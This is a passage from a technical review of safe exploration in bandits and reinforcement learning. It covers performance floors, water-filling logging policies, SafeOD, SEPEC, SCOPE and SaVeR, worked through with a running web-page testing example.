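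The low-rank gap stays open for a similar reason. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) matches the lower bound for ordinary regret, but only when the number of episodes is large. For a related algorithm, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives the minimum as the larger of H⁴d¹⁰ and H⁵d⁶ steps, which is 10¹⁴ steps with ten features and ten steps per episode. If κ + Δ0 = 1, the lower bound's value of C² puts the largest shortfall after only 25,000 episodes, or 250,000 steps. A bound that starts to hold so much later can't lower the estimate of how much the floor slows learning.

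### When a fixed price is still too high

The formula for the learning delay caused by the floor does not contain T, so once a learner has incurred that delay, a longer run does not add to it. The same is true of the linear algorithm in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, which learns from preferences. However, the derivation assumes that each round or episode starts afresh. In a process that never resets, CUCRL2's bound allows the time spent on the baseline to keep growing.

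A limit on a separate cost also slows learning more than a reward floor does. Zuo and Stradi prove that keeping such a limit in every episode can force regret of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), where d is the baseline's margin and ρ is the largest margin any policy can achieve. If ρ = 0.1, the term that grows with T is ten times √T. This happens because the best policy may lie exactly at the limit. The learner can't distinguish it from a policy slightly over the limit, so it has to keep mixing in a safer policy with lower reward. Under a reward floor, a better policy is always further above the floor.

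Playing an optimal baseline loses no clicks, although with κ = 0.05 the learner still needs 400 baseline rounds. If Δ0 is 0.01, it needs 333 rounds and loses 3.3 clicks in total. A better baseline therefore requires more baseline rounds but loses fewer clicks.

A fixed delay can still be too long for a company to accept. In the example with ten states, 6,700 baseline episodes at one a day would take 18 years. With a tolerated loss of 0.2%, Zonlex would show the old page to 9,901 of its first 10,000 visitors. Halving κ roughly doubles the delay when κ is much smaller than Δ0 and roughly quadruples it when κ is much larger. Wu and colleagues also note that if the tolerance shrinks as the planned run gets longer, the delay grows with the run.

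How much the algorithm can explore depends heavily on when the company allows the loss. A tolerance of 0.2% over 10,000 visitors comes to 10 clicks. If Zonlex spread that loss evenly over the run, the algorithm could do almost no exploration. If Zonlex allowed all 10 clicks at the start, like the reserve in Cheng's floor, the ordinary algorithm could begin with the first visitor, and its shortfall would never exceed 10 clicks, even with no additional percentage tolerance.

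### What the worst case leaves out

All these figures depend on C, and the number of baseline rounds grows with its square. Setting C = 2 ignored constants and logarithms. The bound for UCB that Yang and colleagues quote is about 8√(Kt ln t), which makes C about 49 for four pages and 10,000 visitors. The estimate then rises from 133 baseline rounds to about 79,000, far more than the 10,000 rounds in the whole run. A company would get a more useful figure by simulating its algorithm on plausible click rates and measuring the largest shortfall. But that figure would not be guaranteed to hold, so the learner would still need a budget check like LCBCE's while it runs.

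C also has to be large enough for the hardest problem of a given size. In the five-page problem that Wu and colleagues simulated, showing the four new pages equally often yields 0.45 clicks per visitor, exactly the floor, so there is hardly any shortfall to cover. C would be the same if the three worse pages had a click rate of 0.2 instead of 0.4, even though the shortfall would be larger.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of lower bound on regret. In the worst-case bound, every algorithm has regret at least on the order of √(KT) on at least one problem. The other kind applies to each problem separately and grows like log T, with a constant that depends on the problem. It covers only algorithms that do reasonably well on all problems, because an algorithm that always plays the first action has no regret when that action is the best.

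For decision processes, *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that the regret of He and colleagues' algorithm grows only as a power of log T when the best actions are clearly better than the rest. In its simulations, regret late in the run was lower when the smallest gap between actions was larger. Yang and colleagues left open whether similar bounds, which depend on the individual problem, exist under a performance floor, and Wu and colleagues left open the corresponding lower bound.

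Worst-case bounds are also a poor guide to which algorithm to use. Garcelon and colleagues note that Conservative UCB is already close to optimal in the worst case, yet CUCB2 did much better in simulations. The bounds don't measure the quality of the data either. Two learners can lose the same amount of reward but collect very different amounts of information about a policy that someone wants to evaluate later.

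## Designing a fixed logging policy that is safe and informative

A company that mainly wants good data can decide in advance how often to show each page and keep those probabilities fixed while it collects the data. These fixed probabilities are its logging policy. Afterwards, it uses the data to find a better policy, which it tests before adopting. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Optimal Design with Applications in Policy Learning*, describe this approach as the most common practice in industry. They prove that the usual way of choosing the probabilities is often wasteful, and they calculate better ones that meet the same performance floor.

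### Why companies collect first and learn afterwards

An algorithm such as Conservative UCB has to receive each visitor's response and adjust its choices almost immediately, which is hard to build into a large website. A fixed policy needs only a list of probabilities. It also avoids the burst of exploration that many bandit algorithms start with.

Another reason is that adaptive algorithms bias the data. Suppose half of all visitors would click on a new page. An algorithm drops the page if the first visitor doesn't click, and otherwise shows it to one more visitor. The page's observed click rate is then 0 in half of all runs, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter, which averages 0.375 instead of 0.5. The average is too low because the algorithm collects more data after a lucky start, which can correct it, but none after an unlucky one. Nie, Tian and colleagues proved in *Why Adaptively Collected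 Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) that many common algorithms underestimate actions in this way.

Their result applies to a single action chosen in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) showed in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that stopping when the results look good, or reporting only the winning action, pushes the estimate up, so the net bias can go either way. A fixed logging policy removes the bias from adaptive sampling. But if the company then picks the page with the highest observed click rate, that rate is still likely to be higher than the page's true rate.

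For some algorithms, the bias from adaptive sampling is small but shrinks very slowly. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) derives a formula for its size in long runs. When UCB chooses between two pages that each have a click rate of 0.5, the measured rate for each page is too low on average, by about 0.06 standard errors after 10,000 visitors and 0.05 after a million. More exploration reduces the bias but increases regret.

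### Low regret means little data on poor actions

A shortage of data on poor actions is often a bigger problem than bias. Suppose one of five pages has a click rate 0.3 below the best. By the earlier argument, UCB shows this page to at most about 820 of the first 10,000 visitors and 1,230 of the first million. A hundred times as much traffic raises that limit by only about half. A policy that showed all five pages equally often would collect 2,000 observations of this page from 10,000 visitors and 200,000 from a million.

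This is good for revenue, but the company may want to know how bad the page is, or whether it suits some kinds of visitor. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, characterised the designs in which neither regret nor accuracy can improve without making the other worse. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for experiments in which one person's treatment can affect others. If the error in estimating differences between actions shrinks like 1/√T, regret has to grow in proportion to T. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2009), in *Pure Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits Problems*, proved that low regret during learning limits the quality of an algorithm's recommendation, even when it only has to recommend one action at the end.

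Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Beyond ATE*, prove that a fixed randomised trial and pure regret minimisation are both suboptimal for someone who cares about both regret and accuracy. Adaptive sampling can improve accuracy even when regret is ignored. For example, a page with a click rate of 0.5 gives much noisier data than one with a rate of 0.01, because the standard deviations of a single response are 0.5 and 0.1. Showing the noisier page five times as often as the other reduces the total squared error by 31% compared with equal sampling. The company doesn't know these numbers beforehand, but Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, show that estimates from a short pilot are good enough to beat equal sampling at modest sample sizes. They report that many experimenters still use equal sampling because they worry about bias and added variability.

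With a fixed policy, regret grows in proportion to time because the company never stops showing the poor pages. This is tolerable if data collection is short and a floor limits the loss in each round.

### Measuring the quality of the data

Zhu and Kveton measure the quality of a logging policy π by its least-used action:

g(π) = the largest value of 1/π(a) over all actions a.

The number of visitors needed for a given accuracy is proportional to g, so a smaller g is better. After n visitors, about nπ(a) of them have seen page a, so the confidence interval for its click rate extends about √(ln(2/δ)/(2nπ(a))) in each direction. The page with the smallest probability has the widest interval, and its width is proportional to √(g/n). With three pages, equal sampling gives g = 3, the lowest possible value. A policy that shows one of them to only 10% of visitors has g = 10 and needs more than three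 times as many visitors.

A worst-case measure of error suits a company that doesn't yet know which policies it will want to evaluate. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that equal sampling minimises the worst-case error when both the policy to be evaluated and the rewards are unknown. A company that knows which policy it wants to evaluate can do far better. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 well-chosen observations were as useful as 100,000 from equal sampling.

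### What the floor requires when rewards are unknown

Equal sampling gives the best g but may lose too much reward. Suppose the company knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and wants to be certain that the logging policy π earns at least (1 − α) times what the baseline π0 earns.

Then every action must keep at least (1 − α) of its baseline probability:

π(a) ≥ (1 − α)π0(a) for every action a.

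To see why, suppose some page a gets a share less than (1 − α)π0(a). The company can't rule out that this page has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. In that case, the baseline would earn π0(a) and the logging policy less than (1 − α)π0(a), which is below the floor. Conversely, if every page a gets at least (1 − α)π0(a), multiplying each inequality by the page's reward and adding them up shows that the logging policy meets the floor, because rewards are never negative.

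The guarantee uses no confidence intervals, so it holds with certainty in every round, even if click rates change during the experiment. Like EpsMix's guarantee, it applies to the average over the policy's random choices.

### Mixing and water-filling

Zhu and Kveton use an example with three actions, which could be pages to show a user. The baseline chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With a tolerated loss of 20%, the logging policy must choose them with probabilities of at least 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, which leaves a probability of 0.2 to distribute among them.

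The common industry method is to use the baseline for 80% of visitors and choose pages at random for the other 20%. This gives about (0.147, 0.307, 0.547), which is safer than it needs to be, because random choices sometimes land on the baseline's favourite page too. The company can raise the random share to 45% before the third page reaches its minimum of 0.48. The best mixture is therefore

0.55 × (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) + 0.45 × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (0.205, 0.315, 0.48).

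This is still wasteful. The second page has 0.075 more than its minimum, although the first page has the least data. Water-filling instead gives the spare probability to whichever page has the least:

1. Start from the minimum probabilities, (0.08, 0.24, 0.48), with 0.2 to spare.
2. Raise the first page until it is level with the second. This uses 0.16 and gives (0.24, 0.24, 0.48).
3. Raise the first two pages together until the spare probability runs out. Each gets half of the remaining 0.04, which gives (0.26, 0.26, 0.48).

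No safe policy has a higher lowest probability than this one. A safe policy that did would have to give the first two pages more than 0.26 each and the third at least 0.48, which adds up to more than 1. The same argument works for any baseline. Water-filling brings some actions to a common level and leaves the others at the minimum that safety requires. Raising the common level would take probability from actions already at that minimum.

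To estimate every page's click rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence for each page, the company needs about 738 visitors per page. The table shows how many visitors it needs in total:

| Tolerated loss α | Lowest probability, best mixture | Lowest probability, water-filling | Visitors, best mixture | Visitors, water-filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 7,400 | 7,400 |
| 5% | 0.126 | 0.145 | 5,800 | 5,100 |
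| 10% | 0.153 | 0.190 | 4,800 | 3,900 |
| 20% | 0.205 | 0.260 | 3,600 | 2,800 |
| 30% | 0.258 | 0.290 | 2,900 | 2,500 |
| 40% | 0.310 | 0.320 | 2,400 | 2,300 |
| 45% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2,200 | 2,200 |

The first few percent of tolerated loss help most. With water-filling, raising the tolerance from zero to 5% reduces the number of visitors needed by 31%, while raising it from 30% to 40% reduces it by only 9%. All the spare probability goes to the first page until α reaches one sixth, after which the first two pages share it. Once the tolerance exceeds about 44%, equal sampling is safe, so raising it further brings no benefit.

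Water-filling is no better than the best mixture when the baseline uses at most two different probabilities. Zonlex's baseline uses two, because it shows the old page with probability 1 and each new page with probability 0. With four new pages and a 10% tolerance, both methods show the old page to 90% of visitors and each new page to 2.5%. This is the A/B test that the manager found too slow, and it needs about 29,500 visitors to reach the accuracy in the table. If the company knows nothing about the new pages, no other fixed policy with the same guarantee has a better worst case.

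Zhu and Kveton also bound the error for every candidate policy at once. The bound covers an estimator that gives each recorded reward a weight, namely how many times as often the candidate takes that action as the logging policy does. With X contexts (kinds of visitor), K actions and n observations, the error is at most

7g√(X ln(4KXn/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the three-page example with one kind of visitor, 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05, this is 0.93 for the best mixture and 0.73 for water-filling. Both figures are nearly useless for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound supports minimising g, but the interval for each page is a much better guide to how much data to collect.

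### Using what is already known about rewards

Past experiments often give a confidence interval for each page's reward, from a lowest plausible value L(a) to a highest plausible value U(a). The company can then shift more probability from one page to other pages, provided that the reward gained on those pages is sure to make up for the reward lost.

The safety test compares the logging policy with the minimum probabilities (1 − α)π0. It counts every increase at the lowest plausible reward and every reduction at the highest:

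Σ [increase for a × L(a) − reduction for a × U(a)] ≥ 0.

The best safe policy raises the lowest probability as far as this inequality allows. All the conditions are linear, so finding this policy is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If every interval runs from 0 to 1, the increases contribute nothing to the inequality, no reduction is allowed, and the solution has the same g as water-filling.

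Suppose past data put the click rates of the first two pages between 0.4 and 0.5 and that of the third between 0.5 and 0.6. With a 20% tolerance, equal sampling puts the first two pages a total of 0.347 above their minimum probabilities and the third 0.147 below its minimum. The test gives 0.347 × 0.4 − 0.147 × 0.6 = 0.051, so equal sampling is safe, although it was not safe without this information. With a 5% tolerance, the linear program gives about (0.258, 0.258, 0.483). The lowest probability is almost the same as water-filling achieves with a 20% tolerance, so in this example knowing the click rates to within 0.05 reduces the tolerance needed to reach it from 20% to about 5%.

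As with Conservative UCB, the policy is now guaranteed to meet the floor only if the intervals are right. If the third page's click rate has risen to 0.9 since the company collected the past data, and the other two are at 0.4, the policy for the 5% tolerance earns 0.641 clicks per visitor, below the floor of 0.665.

When the policy takes account of the visitor, a company with information about rewards can also offset losses for some kinds of visitor with gains for others. A single linear program then covers everyone and can produce better data, but some visitors may get a policy below the floor for people like them. A company that objects to this can apply the safety test to each group separately. Without information about rewards, the company can't offset losses this way and has to run water-filling separately for each kind of visitor.

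### Many actions with shared features

With 10,000 possible recommendations, g is at least 10,000 even under equal sampling. Sharing information through features, as Conservative Linear UCB does, avoids this. If a is an action's list of d features and rewards are again weighted sums of features, the measure of data quality becomes

g(π) = the largest value of aᵀG(π)⁻¹a, where G(π) = Σ π(a)aaᵀ.

The matrix G(π) records how much data the policy collects in each direction of the feature space, and aᵀG(π)⁻¹a is large if action a points in a direction with little data. A policy that minimises the largest such value over all actions is called a G-optimal design. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this minimum equals d if the actions' feature vectors span all d dimensions. With 10,000 recommendations and 20 features, the minimum is 20, and a good design may be able to leave out most of the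 recommendations.

To add the floor, Zhu and Kveton assume that past data put the unknown weights inside an ellipsoid. Their algorithm, SafeOD, starts from the baseline and improves it in steps. At each step, it uses a linear approximation of g to find the policy that would reduce g most while satisfying the current safety constraints. It then finds the weights in the ellipsoid under which this policy would do worst relative to the floor. If the policy falls below the floor for those weights, SafeOD adds a constraint for them and searches again. Once the policy meets the floor for the whole ellipsoid, SafeOD moves part of the way towards it.

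### How SafeOD performed

In all their experiments, Zhu and Kveton use this version with features and mix a baseline with random exploration in the proportions common in industry, so a 10% tolerance means 90% baseline and 10% random. They report √g, which they call the design width.

The simplest experiment had two unrelated actions with expected rewards of about 1 and 2, a baseline of (0.2, 0.8) and a 10% tolerance:

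| Logging policy | Probabilities | Width √g | Keeps the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry mixture | (0.23, 0.77) | 2.085 | yes |
| SafeOD | (0.33, 0.67) | 1.74 | yes |
| G-optimal design without a floor | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.414 | no |

The mixture needed 43% more data than SafeOD for the same accuracy. When the two rewards were swapped, so that the baseline favoured the worse action, SafeOD chose (0.5, 0.5) as well. The mixture stayed the same and needed more than twice as much data.

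Much of this advantage arises because SafeOD is compared with a cautious mixture that uses only 10% random exploration. With two actions, SafeOD's policy is also a mixture of the baseline and equal sampling, but with about 43% random exploration. Even without information about rewards, the best mixture would be (0.28, 0.72), which needs only 18% more data than SafeOD in the first case and 79% more in the second.

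The next experiment used 100 actions with random features, a random baseline and 50 problems for each setting. With four features and a 10% tolerance, the mixture always met the floor but had large widths, while the G-optimal design had small widths but fell below the floor. SafeOD met the floor with widths in between. To test whether smaller widths lead to better decisions, Zhu and Kveton collected ten noisy observations per feature, chose the action that looked best and measured how far it fell short of the true best. Policies with smaller widths led to better choices. SafeOD came close to the G-optimal design when the tolerance was large or there were many features.

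The last experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One randomly chosen digit had a reward of 1 and the others 0. Each of the 50 runs used 100 random images as actions, with their pixels as features, and estimated the ellipsoid from the dataset. SafeOD never broke the floor at any tolerance tested. Its widths and final choices were only slightly worse than the G-optimal design's, and the mixture's were the worst.

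The two-action experiment shows that a performance floor restricts exploration much more when the baseline favours actions that work well, as a company's baseline usually does. Zhu and Kveton suggest that keeping a floor on real data may restrict exploration only a little. However, their MNIST baseline was random, so its expected reward was probably close to that of equal sampling, and matching 90% of it was easy.

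### Updating the policy a few times

A company may be able to change its policy every few weeks but not after every visitor. SafePE, also from Zhu and Kveton, is for this case. It keeps a cumulative floor relative to a default action whose reward is known, and works in phases:

1. Use the confidence intervals from the previous phase to calculate the safe policy with the best data quality for the actions still under consideration.
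2. Use each action as often as this policy prescribes, starting with the default. The phase is long enough to estimate every remaining action to within ε, which halves from one phase to the next.
3. Drop any new action whose observed average is at least 2ε below the best one.

SafePE never drops the default, because playing it may be necessary to stay above the floor. But once the lower bounds of all remaining actions are above the floor, step 1 gives the default a probability of 0.

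Because the phases get longer, there are at most about log₂(2T) of them in T rounds. With four new pages and a million visitors, SafePE has at most 21 phases and changes the page at most five times in each, whereas Conservative UCB may change the page after every visitor. SafePE's regret is still of the same order as Conservative UCB's, apart from logarithmic factors. Within a phase, the number of times SafePE uses each action does not depend on that phase's results, and its estimates use only that phase's data. This avoids the adaptive-sampling bias but discards older data.

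SafePE can be slow to start. For a million visitors, μ0 = 0.5, a 10% tolerance and a 5% chance of failure, its first phase lasts about 4,800 visitors, 90% of whom see the old page. Each new page gets about 119 visitors, after which the algorithm's very cautious intervals still extend 0.7 in each direction. Even a page with a click rate of 0.6 would have no useful lower bound, so 90% of the roughly 19,000 visitors in the second phase would also see the old page. SafePE also shows each page to one long block of visitors, so if click rates vary with the time of day, it can overrate a page shown when they were high.

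## Collecting data to evaluate a new policy or to learn a task chosen later

Water-filling spreads data as evenly as the floor allows, which suits a company that doesn't yet know what it will want to measure. Often a company does know. It may need a precise estimate of one new policy's value before adopting it, and data on pages that this policy never shows are then useless. At other times a company knows even less, and wants to learn how a system behaves before deciding what the system should achieve. The best safe logging policy is different in each case.

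### Measuring a policy without running it

You can measure a new policy by running it and averaging the rewards, but a performance floor may rule this out because nobody knows yet how good the policy is. Running it can also use more data than necessary.

The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of a target policy π₁ from data that a logging policy π collected. Importance sampling does this with the weights that Zhu and Kveton's error bound assumes: it multiplies each reward by π₁(a)/π(a). The estimate is right on average, provided the logging policy sometimes shows every page that the target might show. When rewards are 0 or 1, the variance of one weighted reward is

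Σ π₁(a)²r(a)/π(a) − V₁²,

where r(a) is the page's click rate and V₁ is the target's value. With n visitors, the variance of the estimate is this number divided by n.

Douglas and colleagues use an example in which page A has a click rate of 0.9 and page B has a click rate of 0.1. The target policy shows A to 10% of visitors and B to the rest, so its value is 0.18. Suppose the baseline does the reverse and earns 0.82, and the company tolerates a 10% loss, which puts the floor at 0.738. The table shows how many visitors each logging policy needs to measure the target's value with a standard error of 0.01, and how many clicks the company loses relative to the baseline while collecting that data.

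| Logging policy | Share shown page A | Clicks per visitor | Variance | Visitors needed | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 10% | 0.18 | 0.148 | 1,476 | 945 |
| Most accurate | 25% | 0.30 | 0.112 | 1,116 | 580 |
| Equal sampling | 50% | 0.50 | 0.148 | 1,476 | 472 |
| Most accurate that is safe for any click rates | 81% | 0.748 | 0.405 | 4,050 | 292 |
| The baseline | 90% | 0.82 | 0.788 | 7,876 | 0 |

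Running the target policy takes 32% more visitors than running the most accurate policy to reach the same accuracy, and it earns less from each visitor. The most accurate policy shows each page a with probability proportional to π₁(a)√r(a), so pages with high click rates get more data than they would under the target. Douglas and colleagues prove that, with this estimator, this policy is never less accurate than the target and never earns less.

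Part of the waste comes from the estimator, though. The company could instead estimate the two click rates separately and average them, weighting each by how often the target shows that page. Over a long run, the variance from running the target would then be about 0.09, lower than any in the table. Running the target would also be the best choice in this example, because responses to the two pages are equally noisy.

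None of the first three policies meets the performance floor. The safe policy needs 2.7 times as many visitors as the target policy but loses less than a third as many clicks.

### Planning with uncertain click rates

The data-collection policy that gives the most accurate estimate depends on click rates that the company rarely knows. Douglas and colleagues prove that, without any information about these rates, running the target policy gives the smallest worst-case error. Running the target is also best when it always makes the same choice in the same situation. For example, if Zonlex wants to measure one new page, showing that page works best, although the floor limits how often Zonlex can show it.

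Rough estimates of the click rates can help or hurt, depending on how noisy they are. Douglas and colleagues recommend moving each estimate a fraction ε²/(ε² + σ²) of the way towards the average for that kind of visitor, where ε is the typical error of an estimate and σ is the typical difference between pages. If both are 0.05, each estimate should move halfway.

A company may also want one dataset for several candidate policies. It should then plan for the root mean square of their probabilities, because the variance depends on squared probabilities. Suppose one candidate never shows a page and another, equally likely to matter, shows it to 80% of visitors. The company should plan as if a single target policy showed the page to 57% of visitors, rather than the average of 40%.

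Equal sampling is the best choice in the worst case when both the target and the rewards are unknown, but Douglas and colleagues point out that it can earn arbitrarily little. If a visitor would click on only one of 10,000 recommendations, equal sampling shows the right one on average once in 10,000 visits. Any useful baseline earns far more than that, so a company with a performance floor needs something like water-filling.

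When there are this many actions, leaving most of them out of data collection can reduce the estimate's error. One simulation had 100,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations and a target policy that chose among the best 200 items. Sampling equally from the 181 most promising items gave a squared error about one-fiftieth that of the best softmax policy, which gives every item some probability. However, leaving items out biases the estimate, and more data will not remove that bias.

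### Comparing a new policy with the baseline

Before adopting a new policy, a company mostly wants to know whether it beats the old one. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) shows that this comparison requires different data than evaluating the new policy alone. In the paper's example, the old policy shows three pages with probabilities (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), and the new policy shows them with probabilities (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). Both show the third page equally often, so its click rate cancels out of the difference between the policies, and showing it doesn't help compare them.

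Their method, SEPEC, minimises

Σ (π₁(a) − π0(a))²/π(a).

Without a floor, the solution shows each page with probability proportional to how much the two policies differ on it, which here gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). An A/B test that splits visitors evenly between the two policies shows the pages with probabilities (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). By this measure, the A/B test needs twice as many visitors.

With a 10% tolerance and no knowledge of rewards, the minimum probabilities are (0.36, 0.09, 0.45). SEPEC adds the spare 0.1 to the second page's probability, giving (0.36, 0.19, 0.45). The common practice of running the baseline for 90% of visitors and the target for 10% needs 29% more data than SEPEC.

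Water-filling would choose the same policy as SEPEC here, so this example doesn't show what SEPEC adds once there is a floor. The two methods differ when the irrelevant page is rare. With a baseline of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a target of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), water-filling gives the spare probability to the third page because that page has the least data, while SEPEC gives it to the second. Water-filling then needs 22% more data than SEPEC for the same accuracy.

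Wan and colleagues prove that no other safe policy has a smaller worst-case variance than SEPEC. The worst case is a problem in which every page has an expected reward of 1 and the maximum noise. The two policies then have the same value, and every term in the variance is as large as it can be. They also prove that no single policy is best on every problem.

Past data can relax the floor, as they do for SafeOD. Depending on the estimator, they can also change which new data are most useful. If rewards are weighted sums of features and the company estimates the weights by regression, SEPEC collects less data in directions that the past data already cover. Under importance sampling, past data don't affect which new data are most useful, because each observation contributes separately.

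Wan and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations for each setting. SEPEC had lower error than both SafeOD and the mixture of baseline and target, and it detected real improvements more often. Its losses from breaking the floor were negligible. An even A/B test and equal sampling were slightly more accurate when the tolerance was very low, but they often fell below the floor. The basic bandit test suited SEPEC because SEPEC's formula treats all actions as equally noisy, and in this test every action's noise had a standard deviation of 3, with mean rewards between 0 and 1.

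SEPEC doesn't improve on Zonlex's A/B test with 10% of visitors on the new page. That test is the best safe comparison because the old policy always shows one page and the new policy always shows another. SEPEC helps when both policies choose among several options at random.

### Evaluating a policy over many steps

In a decision process, importance sampling multiplies the weights of all the actions so far in an episode. If the target policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to take each of ten actions, the episode's weight is 1,024, and a few such episodes can dominate the estimate. Choosing a good logging policy therefore matters more than in a bandit problem.

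Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, look for the logging policy with the lowest variance whose expected cost, such as wear on a machine, is at most (1 + ε) times the target's. Choosing all the probabilities at once is hard, because an action now affects the variance of everything later. Their method, SCOPE, works backwards from the last step. In each state, it minimises the average of

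(π₁(a)/π(a))² × r̃(a)

over the actions that the logging policy would take. The quantity r̃(a) combines the squared expected reward from that point on with the variance that later steps will add. SCOPE solves this problem subject to a limit: the expected cost from that state to the end of the episode must be at most (1 + ε) times what the target would incur from there. This is stricter than a limit on the whole episode.

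Backward induction shows that SCOPE's variance is no higher than the variance from running the target policy. The target always meets a limit of (1 + ε) times its own cost, so it is one of the policies SCOPE can choose. Because SCOPE chooses the policy with the lowest variance, the result holds at the last step. At each earlier step, the variance still to come is already no higher than under the target, so the same argument applies.

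The argument fails if the limit is set relative to the baseline, because the target policy may exceed it. In the two-page example, the floor excludes the target, and the most accurate safe policy has a variance of 0.405, compared with 0.148 for the target. SCOPE's guarantee applies only to evaluating a policy that the company would have been willing to run anyway. If the target causes five times as much wear as the baseline, collecting data with SCOPE may do so too.

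Chen and colleagues tested SCOPE with ε = 0, which allowed it no more cost than the target policy. In grid worlds with 1,000 and 27,000 states, its episodes incurred about 15% less cost than the target's. An earlier method, ODI, which minimises variance without a cost limit, was slightly more accurate per episode, but each episode incurred about 60% more cost than the target's. To match the accuracy that the target reached with 1,000 units of cost, ODI needed 880 units and SCOPE needed 425. SCOPE's saving of 57.5% comes mostly from needing about half as many episodes as the target. In five simulated robot tasks, its saving ranged from 25.4% for a four-legged robot to 57.5% for balancing a pendulum. Each result averages 900 runs, covering 30 target policies.

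The claim that SCOPE strictly satisfies its limit holds only for the exact solution. In practice, it estimates rewards and costs from past data and adds no safety margin for estimation errors. Suppose that in some state the target chooses equally between action A, which costs 2, and action B, which costs 4, so its expected cost is 3. If SCOPE wrongly estimates from the data that B costs 1, it calculates a limit of 1.5 and may choose B 90% of the time, at an estimated cost of 1.1. The true cost is 3.8, which is 27% over the real limit.

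Wrong estimates harm the evaluation less, because the weights depend only on the two policies' probabilities, which are known. The one exception is that SCOPE may drop an action whose expected future reward is estimated to be exactly zero, which also biases the evaluation if the estimate is wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned policy may be inaccurate when past data are scarce and recommend running the target in that case, which doesn't help a company that wanted to avoid running it.

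### Keeping a cumulative floor during evaluation

*SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) again sets the limit relative to the baseline. It requires the usual cumulative floor after every episode, but applies it to a safety value, which can be the reward or something else that should stay high. The goal is to evaluate a target policy as accurately as possible within this floor.

The benchmark for these algorithms is an oracle that is told in advance how noisy each action's reward is. For a single decision, the oracle tries each action in proportion to the target policy's probability of choosing it times the standard deviation of its reward. With n observations, the oracle's squared error shrinks like 1/n. Without a floor, the squared error of good adaptive algorithms exceeds the oracle's by an amount that shrinks like 1/n^1.5, so a hundred times as much data reduces the excess by a factor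 of 1,000.

A floor can make this impossible. Mukherjee and colleagues prove it with three actions:

| Action | Safety value | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Second action | 0.5 + α | 0.001 |
| Third action | 0 | 0.25 |

If the target uses all three actions equally, the oracle spends 89% of its tries on the third, because nearly all the uncertainty is there. With a 10% tolerance, the average safety value must be at least 0.45, so the third action can get at most 25% of the tries, even if all the others go to the second.

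Mukherjee and colleagues call such problems intractable, but a safe learner can still measure the target, and its error still shrinks like 1/n. In this example it needs about 3.3 times as much data as the oracle, and running longer doesn't reduce that ratio.

To exclude these cases, they assume that

√n ≥ x/(Cx − 1), where x = (1 − V⁻/V0)/α.

V⁻ is the lowest safety value that any policy can have, V0 is the baseline's safety value, and C is the largest share that the oracle gives to any action. As printed, the condition doesn't identify when evaluation is hard. In the three-action example, x is 10 and C is 0.89, so the condition holds from the second observation on. It also becomes easier to meet as the tolerance shrinks, although Mukherjee and colleagues write the opposite. The three-action example is therefore a better guide: evaluation is hard when the target depends on actions that are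 both noisy and unsafe.

The SaVeR algorithm runs the baseline whenever a cautious estimate of the exploration budget is negative. Otherwise, it explores with a policy that estimates the safety value of each action during roughly the first √K of K episodes, and then imitates the oracle using deliberately high estimates of the noise. Its excess error relative to an oracle that must also respect the floor shrinks like 1/n^1.5, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate.

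The safety check is weaker than the one in Conservative UCB because it uses the budget before an episode without subtracting what the next policy might lose. The budget starts at zero, which passes the check, so the first episode is exploratory and the total can fall below the floor immediately. A company that has to meet the floor after every episode would need to include the next policy's possible loss in the check.

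The theory assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities, that the baseline always takes the same action in the same state, and that only one path leads to each state. The last assumption fails in most real systems, where different histories can lead to the same state. On a 4 × 4 grid that violates this assumption, SaVeR still evaluated the target policy more accurately than a safe version of running that policy. In bandit tests with 11 actions and with 30 actions based on film ratings, it was also more accurate than SEPEC, which used the baseline action more than the floor required.

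### Exploring before anyone has chosen the reward

All these methods assume a known reward and a given policy, but reward-free exploration assumes neither. The learner first explores without rewards and builds a model of how actions change the state. Someone then chooses a reward function, and the learner must find a nearly optimal policy for it without collecting more data. This is useful when engineers expect to try many reward functions, as they might for a self-driving car. Because no reward exists during exploration, a reward floor is impossible, and any limit has to be on a separate cost.

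In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) require the expected cost of every exploratory episode to stay below a limit τ. The learner starts with a baseline whose cost is at least κ below the limit. Huang et al. note that without some knowledge of this kind, a learner would inevitably break the limit at the beginning.

For each policy, their algorithm SWEET calculates an uncertainty U: the most by which the model's prediction of the policy's total reward or cost could be wrong, whatever the reward or cost function. When the number of states is small, it proceeds as follows:

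1. Run the current policy, which at first is the baseline, and update the model.
2. Add U to the baseline's predicted cost. If the sum is not at least κ/2 below the limit, run the baseline again.
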